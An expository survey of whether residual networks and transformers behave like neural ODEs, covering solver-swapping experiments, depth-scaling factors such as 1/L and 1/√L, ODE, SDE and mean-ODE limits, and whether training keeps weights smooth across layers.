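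Interpolating the residual functions also gives closeness in many cases that Proposition 1 does not cover. Between layers l and l + 1, the interpolated ODE moves the state at roughly the average of the two layers' rates, while the network uses only the first. The difference is half the change from f(x, θₗ) to f(x, θₗ₊₁), divided by L. When we add these differences over all layers, the changes mostly cancel, because each layer's function enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is half the difference between the last function and the first, divided by L, plus terms of order KM/L that arise because the state moves. If M and K stay bounded as L grows, the whole error is therefore of order 1/L, even if neighbouring layers have nothing in common. (In the example with f = l, M grows with depth, so the error persists.)

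The claim by Sander and colleagues that regularity in depth is "necessary to imply closeness to a Neural ODE" is too strong for this choice of ODE. But such an ODE may not simplify anything. If neighbouring layers are very different, F changes greatly within every interval of length 1/L. A solver then needs at least as many steps as the network has layers to follow F, and a network of a different depth has a different ODE.

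The bounds are of limited use for a particular trained network because they depend on e^K. With K = 10 and 100 layers, Proposition 1 allows an error of 11 times C. Several groups have therefore changed the solver in trained models and measured the effect.

### Swapping the solver

*ResNet After All?* (Ott, Katiyar and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to neural ODEs. If a trained model computes the solution of an ODE, a solver with an equal or smaller error should give the same predictions. If accuracy falls sharply with such a solver, the model is a discrete network.

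They trained small models with either Euler's method or a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates F four times per step and has an error proportional to the fourth power of the step size. They then tested each model, without retraining, at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original step size. They also tested the models trained with Euler's method using two more accurate solvers. Each result is an average over five training runs, excluding any in which training failed.

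One task was to classify points on three concentric spheres, where the inner and outer spheres belong to the same class. A two-dimensional model trained with two Euler steps reached high accuracy, but the paths of points from different classes crossed, and the final classifier relied on the crossings. When this model was run with four steps, the crossings no longer separated the classes and accuracy fell sharply. A model trained with small steps kept its accuracy under finer solvers.

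Accuracy under the original solver showed no clear dependence on the step size, so it did not reveal which kind of model training had produced. The difference appeared only after the solver was swapped. Models became independent of the solver between 65 and 129 evaluations of F for the spheres, and between 17 and 33 for CIFAR-10. An earlier version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), also gives ranges of 9 to 16 for MNIST and 33 to 65 for a task whose labels come from a real ODE. In that task, a particle moves through a landscape with friction, and the model has to predict which of three valleys it ends up in. A model trained on this task with eight steps still had crossing paths, so data from an ODE do not ensure that a model learns one.

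These thresholds depend on a generous tolerance. Ott and colleagues found them with the same rule they use to adjust the step size during training. Every 50 iterations, their method compares the model's accuracy under the training solver with its accuracy under a more precise one. It halves the step if the two differ by more than 10 percentage points and otherwise lengthens it by 10%. Ten points is a large difference on CIFAR-10, where the models reached only about 55% accuracy.

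Accuracy can drop even when paths do not cross, because small errors that all push in the same direction can add up to a distortion that the classifier learns to use. Ott and colleagues show this with an ODE that rotates points faster the further out they are. Euler's method with a step of about 0.003 moves four points into positions where a straight line separates the two classes. With a step ten times smaller, no straight line separates them, although the paths do not cross in either case. Accuracy can also remain stable when the hidden states are inaccurate, because a classifier gives the same label to any two states on the same side of its decision boundary. Showing closeness in the sense of Proposition 1 therefore requires comparing the hidden states themselves.

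### Refining the steps

In *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks*, Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020) argue that a network is not an integrator just because it has the same algebraic form as one. An integrator is a numerical method for solving ODEs, such as Euler's method. They take three requirements from numerical analysis: as the step size Δ shrinks, the error of a single step must shrink faster than Δ, the total error must go to zero, and it must do so at the method's known rate.

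Queiruga and colleagues first test a swinging pendulum, whose exact motion is known. A small network with 50 hidden units takes the pendulum's angle and velocity and outputs a rate of change. They placed this network inside one step of either Euler's method or a Runge–Kutta method and trained it to predict the next sample, with samples 0.01 apart. The Euler version has the form of a residual block. Both versions followed the pendulum accurately at the original step size. At half the step size, the Runge–Kutta version remained accurate, but the Euler version drifted away from the true motion. Euler's method applied to the pendulum's actual equation became more accurate at the smaller step size, as expected.

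We can see the reason in a smaller example. Suppose the data follow dx/ds = x and the samples are 1 apart, so each is e times the one before. A residual block x + gx fits them perfectly if g = e − 1, about 1.718. The true rate of change is x, but the block has learned the average rate over the whole interval, which already includes the error that Euler's method would otherwise make. With finer steps that error shrinks, and the learned compensation remains:

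| Method | One step | Two half steps | Ever finer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler with the true rate, x | 2 | 2.25 | 2.718 |
| Euler with the learned rate, 1.718x | 2.718 | 3.456 | 5.575 |

If the block is a fourth-order Runge–Kutta step, the learned rate is about 1.004x, and two half steps give 2.727. The method's error is so small that training has little to compensate for.

Queiruga and colleagues also moved trained networks from one integrator to another, and the results matched numerical theory. A network trained in a midpoint method, which evaluates the rate halfway through each step, worked well inside fourth-order Runge–Kutta, and its error fell by orders of magnitude at large step sizes. A network trained with Euler's method became far less accurate in the midpoint method or Runge–Kutta, even at the original step size. In a related result, *Accuracy and Architecture Studies of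 Residual Neural Network solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that when residual networks learn to solve ODEs, the accuracy of the training targets determines their error, so the networks can't be understood simply as Euler's method.

A network that fails this test can still have hidden states that lie on a smooth solution of some ODE. For example, the block x + 1.718x multiplies its input by e, as the flow of dx/ds = x does in time 1, and the states of the Euler-trained pendulum network followed a real pendulum. But reading such a network's update as a rate of change does not give this ODE. Queiruga and colleagues' conclusion that the link between ResNets and continuous dynamics is "superficial at best" is therefore fair for the update rule, but not necessarily for the hidden states.

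Image classification has no known ODE to compare with, so Queiruga and colleagues tested whether accuracy holds up when the step size or integrator changes. Their networks have three runs of residual blocks, separated by layers that shrink the image, with 32 sets of weights in each run. To define F between layers, they kept each layer's weights constant over its interval of depth-time. Doubling the number of Euler steps then means applying every layer twice, each time with half the step size.

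The network trained with Euler's method is an ordinary ResNet. Its error was lowest at the number of steps used in training and rose sharply when that number changed even slightly, and the network failed badly with other integrators. Networks trained with Runge–Kutta steps behaved quite differently, as their CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table show. The first two rows are averages, and the others reuse the weights from the best Runge–Kutta run, which reached 93.70% accuracy.

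| Integrator in training | Integrator in testing | Steps per run of blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Euler | 32 | 93.84% |
| Runge–Kutta | Runge–Kutta | 32 | 93.57% |
| Runge–Kutta | Euler | 32 | 93.55% |
| Runge–Kutta | Runge–Kutta, 3/8 variant | 11 | 93.44% |
| Runge–Kutta | Runge–Kutta, 3/8 variant | 6 | 92.28% |

The ResNets in the first and third rows have the same layers, the same number of weights and nearly the same accuracy, but of the two, only the third-row network has weights that also work in other integrators. A ResNet's architecture and accuracy are therefore not enough to tell whether it is close to the ODE defined by its updates.

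In the last row, the solver evaluates F at only 19 different depth-times, so it skips at least 13 of the 32 sets of weights in each run. The network loses only 1.4 percentage points. As with deleted blocks, redundant layers could explain this small loss just as well as a smooth path could.

The weights of the Runge–Kutta network also changed more gradually from layer to layer. This may be partly due to how the network grew during training. It started with one set of weights per run, and the number of sets then doubled five times, with each set copied into two neighbouring layers. However, Queiruga and colleagues report nearly identical results, apart from training time, for Runge–Kutta networks trained at full depth from the start.

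### ResNets with an explicit step size

Sander and colleagues worked with larger ResNets. They first trained ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer network, with and without a factor 1/L in front of each update. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.5% both times, and on ImageNet it was 77.9% with the factor and 77.8% without it. These results show that the factor does no harm in training, but they don't show that the network is close to an ODE, because the weights can absorb the factor at a fixed depth.

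They also trained ResNets in which all blocks within a stage (a run of blocks that work at the same image size) share the same weights. With shared weights and the factor 1/L, adding blocks means taking finer Euler steps for the same F, which amounts to changing the solver. The CIFAR-10 network had 4 blocks per stage and an accuracy of 95.25%. When they moved its weights into deeper networks, accuracy stayed above 94.5%. On ImageNet, a network with 8 blocks per stage had an accuracy of 73.1%, and accuracy stayed above 72% in deeper networks.

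These networks are much more accurate than those of Ott and colleagues, and they pass with few steps. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a capable image classifier can be insensitive to its step size. Sharing weights does not guarantee this insensitivity, because the models of Ott and colleagues also shared weights and still failed when trained with coarse steps. Sharing also lowers accuracy, as the ImageNet network is almost five points less accurate than ResNet-101, whose blocks all have their own weights.

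For ordinary ResNets with separate weights, Sander and colleagues tried the adjoint method, which recomputes the hidden states backwards from the output. They used it only in the third stage of ResNet-101, which has 23 blocks, and computed all other gradients in the usual way, but training on ImageNet failed.

It is tempting to treat this as a test of whether ResNet-101 is an ODE, with success as proof that it is. But the method depends on something weaker. To undo layer l, it subtracts that layer's update, evaluated at the state after the layer instead of the state before it:

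h̃ₗ = h̃ₗ₊₁ − (1/L)·f(h̃ₗ₊₁, θₗ).

Here h̃ is the recomputed state. Their Proposition 3 bounds the resulting error by (e^K − 1)·M/L, plus terms of order 1/L², where M again bounds the size of f and K bounds its Lipschitz constant. The bound doesn't depend on the difference between neighbouring layers, because each layer is reversed with its own weights. The only mismatch is between f(hₗ₊₁, θₗ) and f(hₗ, θₗ), which is small if the state moves little in one layer and f changes slowly with the state.

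In the example with alternating weights, f does not depend on the state, so the backward pass recovers every hidden state exactly, even though the ODE with interpolated weights is wrong by 2/3. Success with the adjoint method would therefore show that updates are small and vary gently with the state. By the cancellation argument above, such a network is close to an ODE with interpolated residual functions, but this ODE may change as abruptly as the layers do. The failure on ResNet-101 suggests that, with 23 blocks, its updates are still too large or too sensitive to the state to be reversed accurately.

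Sander and colleagues also trained simpler ResNets of various depths on CIFAR images. The adjoint method gave large test errors in shallow networks but matched ordinary backpropagation in deep ones. They also tried networks built on Heun's method, in which each update combines the weights of two neighbouring layers. In these networks, the leading term of the reversal error does shrink as neighbouring weights become more alike. With the adjoint method, they trained better than ResNets at most depths and about equally well at the others. This is consistent with weights that vary smoothly from layer to layer, but Heun's method could also do better because the constants in its error are smaller. A direct test would compare the weights of neighbouring layers in networks trained at several depths.

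## Which limits can a residual network have as layers are added?

What such a comparison should show depends on the limit, and an ODE is only one of the possibilities. Write the network as

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + α·f(hₗ, θₗ),

where the factor α shrinks as the number of layers L grows. Two choices largely determine the limit: how fast α shrinks, and how the weights θₗ vary between neighbouring layers.

### Adding up L numbers

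Suppose that the hidden state is a single number and that layer l adds α·vₗ to it, whatever the state is. The output is then the input plus α(v₁ + … + v_L), so the limit as layers are added depends on how fast the sum grows.

If every vₗ is 1, the sum is L, and the factor 1/L keeps the total at 1. More generally, if vₗ = v(l/L) for a smooth function v, the factor 1/L turns the sum into an average over depth, which approaches the integral of v from 0 to 1. The hidden states then approach the solution of dh/ds = v(s).

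If each vₗ is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, most of the sum cancels. The variances of independent numbers add, so the sum has variance L and a typical size of √L. With the factor 1/L, the total has a typical size of 1/√L, which approaches zero as layers are added. With the factor 1/√L, its typical size stays at 1, and the hidden states follow a random walk.

A biased coin that gives 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise has an average of 0.5. When each toss is scaled by 1/L, the total over L layers keeps this average, while its random fluctuations shrink toward zero as L grows. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total.

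| Updates vₗ | Layers | Total with factor 1/L | Total with factor 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Always 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Fair coin | 100 | 0 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 1 |
| Fair coin | 10,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 1 |
| Biased coin | 100 | 0.5 ± 0.087 | 5 ± 0.87 |
| Biased coin | 10,000 | 0.5 ± 0.009 | 50 ± 0.87 |

In a real network, each update also depends on the current state, so proofs of these limits have to control how early differences spread through later layers.

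### Depth-smooth weights and the ODE limit

Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, give a precise version of the smooth case. They assume that the weights of layer l are the values at l/L of a bounded Lipschitz function of depth-time. With α = 1/L, every hidden state then lies within c/L of the solution of one ODE, where c does not depend on L. This is essentially the convergence theorem for Euler's method, because under this assumption networks of all depths share the same F.

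For such weights, 1/L is the critical factor. With the update f(h) = h and 100 layers, the network multiplies its input by 2.70 if the factor is 1/L, by about 13,800 if it is 1/√L, and by 1.01 if it is 1/L². Marion and colleagues prove that any factor 1/L^β with β above 1 leads to the identity map, which leaves the input unchanged. They prove the explosion for β below 1 only for linear networks with a suitable weight matrix. A general proof would need some such condition, because the update f(h) = −h shrinks the state instead.

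The theorem takes smooth weights for granted. Thorpe and van Gennip (2018), in *Deep Limits of Residual Neural Networks*, instead obtain them from the training objective. They use the factor 1/L and add a penalty on differences between neighbouring layers,

L · Σ |Kₗ − Kₗ₋₁|²,

where Kₗ is the weight matrix of layer l. (Similar terms apply to the other weights.) If neighbouring matrices differ by 1/L, the sum has about L terms of size 1/L², and the penalty is about 1. A single jump of size 1 costs L. Networks that keep the penalty bounded must therefore shrink every jump at least as fast as 1/√L.

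Thorpe and van Gennip prove that the weights minimizing this objective converge, along a subsequence of depths, to weights that minimize the corresponding objective for an ODE. The restriction to a subsequence matters because several solutions may be equally good, and networks of different depths may have different ones. Their corollary on the outputs of the trained networks also depends on a conjecture. The result idealizes training by assuming exact minimizers, which gradient descent may not find, and a smoothness penalty that ordinary training does not include.

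### Independent weights and the SDE limit

Ordinary training starts from independent random weights in every layer, usually with mean zero. Neighbouring layers then differ as much in a 1,000-layer network as in a 10-layer one, so the weights do not follow a smooth function of depth-time.

Marion and colleagues show that the critical factor for this kind of initialization is 1/√L. Their update has the form V·g(h), where V is a random matrix, and its effect on the squared length of the hidden state is

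|hₗ₊₁|² = |hₗ|² + α²|V·g(hₗ)|² + 2α·hₗ·(V·g(hₗ)).

The last term averages to zero because V has mean zero and is independent of the earlier layers. Their assumptions keep the average of |V·g(h)|² between |h|²/2 and |h|². The expected squared length therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + α² per layer, or (1 + α²)^L overall. This is the calculation for f(h) = h with α² in place of α, which is why the critical exponent drops from 1 to 1/2. With α = 1/√L, the total factor is at most e. With α = 1/L, it tends to 1, and the untrained network approaches the identity.

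Gradients follow the same pattern, and *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) adopts 1/√L because it stabilizes both hidden states and gradients. Marion and colleagues simulated 10,000 random networks with 1,000 layers each and the factor 1/√L. In the middle half of the networks, the last hidden state was between 1.21 and 1.34 times as long as the first.

With this factor, the limit is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), in which the change in a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, replaces the smooth change ds. Over any interval of length Δ, a Brownian motion changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance Δ, independently of its earlier changes. Up to a constant factor, a Gaussian weight matrix divided by √L has the same distribution as such a change over an interval of length 1/L. Each layer is therefore one step of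 the Euler–Maruyama method, the version of Euler's method for SDEs. For the simplest block, V·σ(h) with a fixed nonlinear function σ, Marion and colleagues prove that the average distance between the network and the SDE's solution is at most c/√L for some constant c.

The SDE's solution is continuous but jagged. It changes by about √Δ over an interval Δ, so its average speed is about 1/√Δ, which grows without bound as the interval shrinks. When a network with L layers follows an ODE, its updates have size 1/L, so their lengths add up to 1 and their squared lengths add up to 1/L. When it follows an SDE, the updates have size 1/√L, and these sums are √L and 1. The SDE's path also depends on the random draw of the weights, however many layers there are, whereas an ODE limit gives one path per input.

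Marion and colleagues studied cases in between by taking the layers' weights from a fractional Brownian motion, a random process with an adjustable smoothness H between 0 and 1. Neighbouring weights are independent at H = 1/2. Above 1/2 they are positively correlated, and they become equal as H approaches 1. At H = 0.75, their correlation is 0.41 at any depth. A sum of L such numbers has a typical size of L^H, which suggests the factor 1/L^H. In experiments with 1,000 layers, the boundary between explosion and identity was near this factor for H between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, where neighbouring weights tend to cancel, the boundary stayed at 1/√L, presumably because the squared lengths in the equation above still accumulate.

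All of these results describe networks before training. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) reports at least three scaling regimes in trained networks. Marion and colleagues trained their networks for ten passes through MNIST and CIFAR-10, choosing the best learning rate for each. Networks that started far inside the explosive regime could not learn. Those that started near the identity, the "trivial" case, performed about as well as those at the critical factor, though perhaps slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

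### The mean ODE

If a residual network with independent weights and the factor 1/L starts as the identity, everything else it computes must come from training. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) shows that the hidden state of the trained network can follow a smooth path through the layers even though the weights never vary smoothly from one layer to the next.

One example is a network with a one-dimensional state h, where each of the L layers computes h + (vₗ/L)·h and vₗ is either 4 or −2 with equal probability. About half of the layers push the state away from zero, and the rest pull it back. Over a small fraction of the depth, the state hardly changes, so many layers act on nearly the same state and their updates average out. The average of vₗ is 1, so as L grows, the network approaches the solution of dh/ds = h, which multiplies its input by e. The typical relative error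 is about 3/√L, or 3% with 10,000 layers.

In the general version, each layer contains m units, such as neurons or attention heads:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (1/(Lm)) · [φ(hₗ, z₁) + … + φ(hₗ, zₘ)].

Here φ gives the contribution of one unit, and z₁ to zₘ are the weights of the units in layer l. The limit is the mean ODE,

dh/ds = E[φ(h, Z(s))],

where E is the average over the distribution of unit weights Z(s) at depth-time s. This distribution has to vary smoothly with depth, but the weights themselves can differ wildly from one layer to the next. In the previous section, interpolating the residual functions also allowed abrupt changes between layers, but it gave every network its own ODE. The mean ODE is the same for all random draws and all depths.

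#### How fast networks approach it

For a fixed number of coordinates in the hidden state, Chizat proves that after a given number of gradient steps, the distance from the limit is, with high probability, at most a constant times

1/L + 1/√(Lm).

The first term is the error of Euler's method. The second is the sampling error from averaging Lm random draws, one for each unit in each layer. A network with 100 layers and one unit per layer has terms of 0.01 and 0.1. With 100 units per layer, both terms are 0.01, and widening the layers further mainly reduces the second. Earlier proofs gave an error of 1/L + 1/√m, which vanishes only if the layers also become infinitely wide. In Chizat's result, the error vanishes as depth increases, even with m = 1.

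He checked the rates on a small problem with ten random input–output pairs and ten-dimensional hidden states. After 100 gradient steps, when the training error was close to zero, the distance from a very large reference network closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(Lm).

The bound is weaker when we account for the number of coordinates, n. For blocks made of two-layer networks, the sampling term is √(n/(Lm)) times an unknown constant, provided m grows at least in proportion to n. Many transformers use m = 4n in their MLP blocks, which makes the square root 1/(2√L), or 0.05 for 100 layers. Widening such a model in fixed proportions therefore does not reduce the sampling term.

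#### Why training preserves it

A neuron with input weights u and output weights v adds v·ρ(u·h) to the hidden state h, where ρ is a nonlinear function. Before training, v has mean zero and is independent of u, so the average contribution is zero and the hidden state stays constant under the mean ODE. For a single input, a gradient step changes v by −η·ρ(u·h)·a, where η is the learning rate and a is the adjoint, the loss's sensitivity to the hidden state. This change alone makes the average contribution −η·E[ρ(u·h)²]·a, which is in a direction that reduces the loss. The step also changes u, which adds a second term in the same direction if the coordinates of v are independent and have equal variance. These small shifts add up across layers, while the random parts cancel.

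The hidden state and the adjoint both vary smoothly along the mean ODE, so two neurons in neighbouring layers that start with the same weights receive nearly the same gradients and stay alike. The distribution of weights therefore stays smooth in depth, even though neighbouring layers can remain different because their neurons started with different weights.

The theorem does not cover training until convergence at every depth. Its constants depend on the number of gradient steps multiplied by the learning rate, and Chizat's bound on how quickly the distribution can change with depth grows exponentially in that product. He also needs a learning rate that grows with Lm to offset each unit's small gradient.

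#### Between the mean ODE and the SDE

Multiplying the updates by an extra factor A that grows more slowly than √(Lm) still gives an ODE if the updates initially average zero. But each weight then has to move only about 1/A to change the output by a fixed amount. For large A, a unit's contribution is nearly linear in these changes, and what the unit responds to hardly changes. Chizat calls this the lazy regime and cites experiments suggesting that it performs worse. At A = √(Lm), the initial random part no longer vanishes, and the first pass through the network follows an SDE. With one unit per layer, the overall factor on the updates is then 1/√L.

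Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, argue that units can still learn when the limit is an SDE. They let n grow with Lm so that n/(Lm) approaches a positive constant, and the random part then remains in the limit without the extra factor A. In networks of the usual shapes, m is proportional to n, so the ratio falls as 1/L and the limit is an ODE. The 1/L and 1/√L rules are therefore reliable only when the number of coordinates stays fixed.

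Zhou and Bordelon also show how layers and units can trade places. Two consecutive layers can become one layer of twice the width, in which both groups of units read the same state. The only change is that the second group no longer sees the first group's update, so near an ODE limit one merger has an effect of order 1/L². Merging all layers in pairs has a total effect of order 1/L. In a network close to its mean ODE, the order of neighbouring layers therefore hardly matters, however different their weights are. (Zhou and Bordelon still found differences in performance when they trained language models in these different shapes.)

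### Limiting equations for transformers

In a transformer, the limit is a system of equations for all token positions together. If hᵢ is the residual stream at position i, Chizat's mean ODE becomes

dhᵢ/ds = ½·E[attention(hᵢ; h₁, …, h_T)] + ½·E[MLP(hᵢ)],

where T is the number of positions. The factors of ½ appear because attention and MLP blocks alternate, so each type makes up half of the depth. Applying them in turn or adding their updates together makes a difference of order 1/L² per pair, which adds up to order 1/L.

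The stream at one position can have the same vector at the same depth-time under two different prompts and then change differently, because the attention term also depends on the streams at other positions. The rule that distinct solutions cannot meet applies only to the streams at all positions taken together.

In models that predict the next token, a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so the first position evolves alone and each later one depends on those before it. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, prove that these models have an ODE limit if the layer weights converge, on average over the depth, to a function of depth-time. This condition allows a few abrupt changes between layers but not independent weights in every layer.

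Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, prove convergence to a mean ODE for independent initial weights and training with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models. With depth L and H attention heads per layer, the rate is 1/L + 1/(L^(1/3)·√H). The second term, from sampling, shrinks more slowly with depth than Chizat's. However, the bound holds for all inputs in a bounded region, including those outside the training data, and its constants do not depend on the number of tokens. The theorem does not cover standard language models because it assumes only unmasked attention blocks, without MLPs or normalization.

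#### Clustering with fixed and random weights

These equations let researchers study tokens as interacting particles. In a line of work that includes results by Geshkovski and colleagues, attention with fixed weights draws the tokens together into clusters. The simplest case has two tokens of length 1, each of which moves towards the other with weight w while normalization keeps its length fixed. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, then

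dc/ds = 2w(1 − c²).

The right-hand side is positive unless the tokens coincide or are exactly opposite, so the tokens approach each other from any other position. They never merge in finite time, because distinct solutions of the joint ODE cannot meet. They therefore cluster only in the limit of infinite time, and a flow from time 0 to time 1 may only begin to bring them together.

*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed value matrix, which acts on the attention output, with a new random one in every layer. The model scales the updates by 1/√L, rescales each token to length 1 after every layer, and has no MLP blocks. Its limit is a system of SDEs in which all tokens share the same noise, because they pass through the same random matrices. The system also contains a term that pulls the tokens inwards, which comes from the rescaling.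 A sideways step of size 1/√L increases a token's squared length by 1/L, so L steps add a fixed amount that the rescaling must remove. With steps of size 1/L, the total would be only 1/L, which vanishes as L grows.

Shared noise changes where the tokens end up. Two tokens at the same place receive the same random push and stay together. Two opposite tokens have opposite attention outputs, so the random matrix pushes them in opposite directions and they stay opposite. Fedorov and colleagues prove that these two arrangements are the only possible outcomes for two tokens, and that for some settings the tokens converge to the opposite arrangement with positive probability. The same attention mechanism can therefore have different long-run behaviour in its ODE and SDE limits. The theorem assumes random value matrices and fixed query and key matrices, and does not describe a trained model.

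### Do neighbouring updates have to agree?

If the weights vary smoothly with depth, neighbouring updates must point in almost the same direction when L is large, except where they are close to zero. Convergence to the mean ODE does not require this. In the example with factors of 4 and −2, neighbouring updates point in opposite directions half the time. The average product of two neighbouring factors is 1 and their average square is 10, so their similarity, the ratio of the two, is 0.1. If each layer averages m such factors, the similarity is 1/(1 + 9/m), which is 0.5 with nine units and 0.99 with 900.

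Dissimilar updates in neighbouring layers are therefore evidence against weights that vary smoothly with depth, but not against a smooth path. Either a mean ODE or an SDE could produce such updates, and telling the two apart requires networks of several depths. As the number of layers L grows, the sum of squared update lengths falls as 1/L under a mean ODE and stays about the same under an SDE.

The table assumes a fixed number of coordinates. For the mean ODE, the factor 1/L applies to the average over a layer's units.

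| Factor | Weights from layer to layer | Limit | Must neighbouring updates point the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/L | Depth-smooth | ODE | Yes, ever more closely as L grows |
| 1/L | Independent, with average update zero | Identity | No |
| 1/L | Different, but with a distribution that varies smoothly with depth | Mean ODE | No, although their average must not vanish if the state is to move |
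| 1/L^H, with H between 1/2 and 1 | Positively correlated | Stable in experiments at initialization | No, but they agree more often than not |
| 1/√L | Independent, with average update zero | SDE | No, they are uncorrelated |
| 1/√L | Depth-smooth | Usually explosion | Yes, while the state changes little per layer |

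## Does training lead residual networks to a smooth limit?

If the weights of a residual network vary smoothly with depth before training, gradient descent tends to keep them smooth. Mathematicians have proved this under fairly strict conditions. However, most networks start from independent random weights, and training does not remove the differences between neighbouring layers. Researchers compared the trained weights of networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and found three different outcomes, none of which matched the usual neural ODE.

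### Linear networks

Sander and colleagues proved that smoothness survives training in networks with linear updates, f(h, θ) = θh, where θ is a matrix. Such a network multiplies its input by

P = (I + θ_L/L) ··· (I + θ₂/L)(I + θ₁/L),

where I is the identity matrix. Training adjusts the weights until P is close to a target matrix B.

With a one-dimensional hidden state, P and B are just numbers. The derivative of the loss (P − B)² with respect to θₗ is

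(2/L)·(P − B)·P/(1 + θₗ/L).

Only the last denominator differs between layers, and it is within order 1/L of 1, so training shifts all the weights by nearly the same amount. Suppose the target is B = e. If every weight starts at 0, they all end near 1, and the network is a good Euler approximation of dh/ds = h. If the weights start at 1 and −1 in alternate layers, training adds about 1 to each, and they end near 2 and 0. Both networks fit the target, and training leaves the differences between neighbouring layers almost unchanged.

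With more dimensions, the gradient for a layer depends on the product of the layers before it and the product of the layers after it. Moving to the next layer changes each product only by a factor close to I, so neighbouring gradients still differ by order 1/L. Sander and colleagues assume that the starting matrices have norm at most 1/4, that neighbouring ones differ by order 1/L, and that the initial loss is small. Neighbouring weights then stay within order 1/L of each other however long training lasts. If the starting weights also approach a function of depth-time at the rate 1/L, so do the trained weights, and the network converges to a linear neural ODE. They prove this rate by comparing a network with one twice as deep and showing that layer l of the shallower network stays close to layer 2l of the deeper one.

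The condition on the initial loss is very strict. For inputs with uncorrelated coordinates and a mean square of 1, P must start within about 0.04 of the target. If all weights start at zero, P starts as the identity, so the theorem does not cover a one-dimensional network that has to learn to multiply its input by 1.05. The proof uses the condition to keep the weights small, and the example with B = e suggests that smoothness often holds without it.

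### Nonlinear networks

In a follow-up to the work on untrained networks described above, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs*, extended the result to nonlinear networks. Their main example uses the block

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (1/(L√m))·Vₗ·σ(Wₗhₗ/√q),

where q is the number of coordinates in the hidden state, m is the number of units in the layer, and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. Every Vₗ starts at zero, and every Wₗ starts as the same Gaussian random matrix. Before training, the network therefore passes its input through unchanged and trivially follows dh/ds = 0. The theorem says that it still follows an ODE once training has given it something to compute.

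The proof uses two time variables, depth-time s for position in the layers and training time t for progress through training. Marion and colleagues use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so each weight follows a differential equation in t.

For a block of the form hₗ + (1/L)·f(hₗ, θₗ), the gradient for layer l, multiplied by L, combines the hidden state at that layer, the adjoint (the loss's sensitivity to the hidden state) and the layer's own weights. The hidden state and the adjoint change by only order 1/L from one layer to the next, so two neighbouring layers with equal weights receive nearly equal gradients. If their weights differ by D, the gradients can differ by a further amount proportional to D. The difference therefore obeys

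dD/dt ≤ c₁D + c₂/L,

with constants c₁ and c₂ that do not depend on the depth. Starting from D = 0, this gives

D(t) ≤ (c₂/c₁)·(e^(c₁t) − 1)/L.

At any fixed training time, neighbouring weights are thus within order 1/L of each other.

This does not yet show that networks of different depths approach the same limit, because the weights of a 100-layer network and a 1,000-layer network could trace smooth but dissimilar curves across the layers. Marion and colleagues rule this out with the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which says that any sequence of curves with common bounds on their size and steepness has a convergent subsequence. Every such limit solves the same differential equation in training time from the same starting point. That equation has only one solution, so all the limits are equal and the whole sequence converges. The hidden states also converge, for every input in a bounded region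 and every training time up to a fixed end. This version of their theorem applies to training with capped gradients, because gradient flow could otherwise diverge in finite time.

For unlimited training time, Marion and colleagues require the layer width m to be at least proportional to the number of training examples n, and the depth to be at least proportional to √(nq). Under these conditions, the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large, so training can't stall. The loss falls exponentially, and the limiting neural ODE fits the training data exactly.

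However, the targets must be tiny, since the bound on their mean square contains the factor 1/(n⁴q³). The guarantee against stalling also holds only while each layer's weights stay within a certain distance of their starting values. That distance is at most 0.5/√(nq), or 0.004 with 1,000 examples and 16 coordinates. The theorem describes networks whose weights barely change during training, much as in the lazy regime that Chizat associates with poor performance.

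### How much depends on the assumptions

**The starting weights.** Layers can start with different weights if these follow any smooth random function of depth-time, such as one whose values are strongly correlated over a tenth of the depth. In a 100-layer network, corresponding weights in neighbouring layers could then have a correlation of 0.995. With independent weights, D starts at the same size whatever the network's depth, and the inequality above only limits how fast D can grow.

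**The factor 1/L.** The theorems multiply the updates by 1/L and the learning rate of the residual layers by L. A factor α on an update also multiplies the gradient of its weights, so at a fixed learning rate the weights move by order α. Each update then changes by order α², and L layers change the output by order Lα². With α = 1/L, this change vanishes as layers are added unless the learning rate grows, whereas with α = 1/√L it keeps a fixed size at a fixed learning rate.

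*Convergence and Implicit Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (2022) reports experiments on networks of 8 to 1,024 layers that fit this calculation. With the factor fixed at L^(−p), the trained updates scaled roughly as L^(−2p), whatever the initial size of the weights. When training could also change the factor, it stayed near 1/√L in networks that started there. According to Sander and colleagues, the paper also proves that with the factor 1/√L, the trained weights have a limit that is continuous in depth but rougher than their own limit, so the weights of neighbouring layers can differ by order 1/√L.

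Other evidence about the best factor is mixed. *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) derives 1/√L from how random networks respond to differences between inputs, and finds that the best factor hardly depends on settings other than depth. It also cites an experiment by Bachlechner and colleagues in which trainable factors that started at zero ended up proportional to 1/L, so training does not lead to the same factor from every starting value.

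**Gradient flow.** Real training takes finite steps and computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. This probably matters little, because all layers use the same batch at each step, so neighbouring layers still receive similar gradients.

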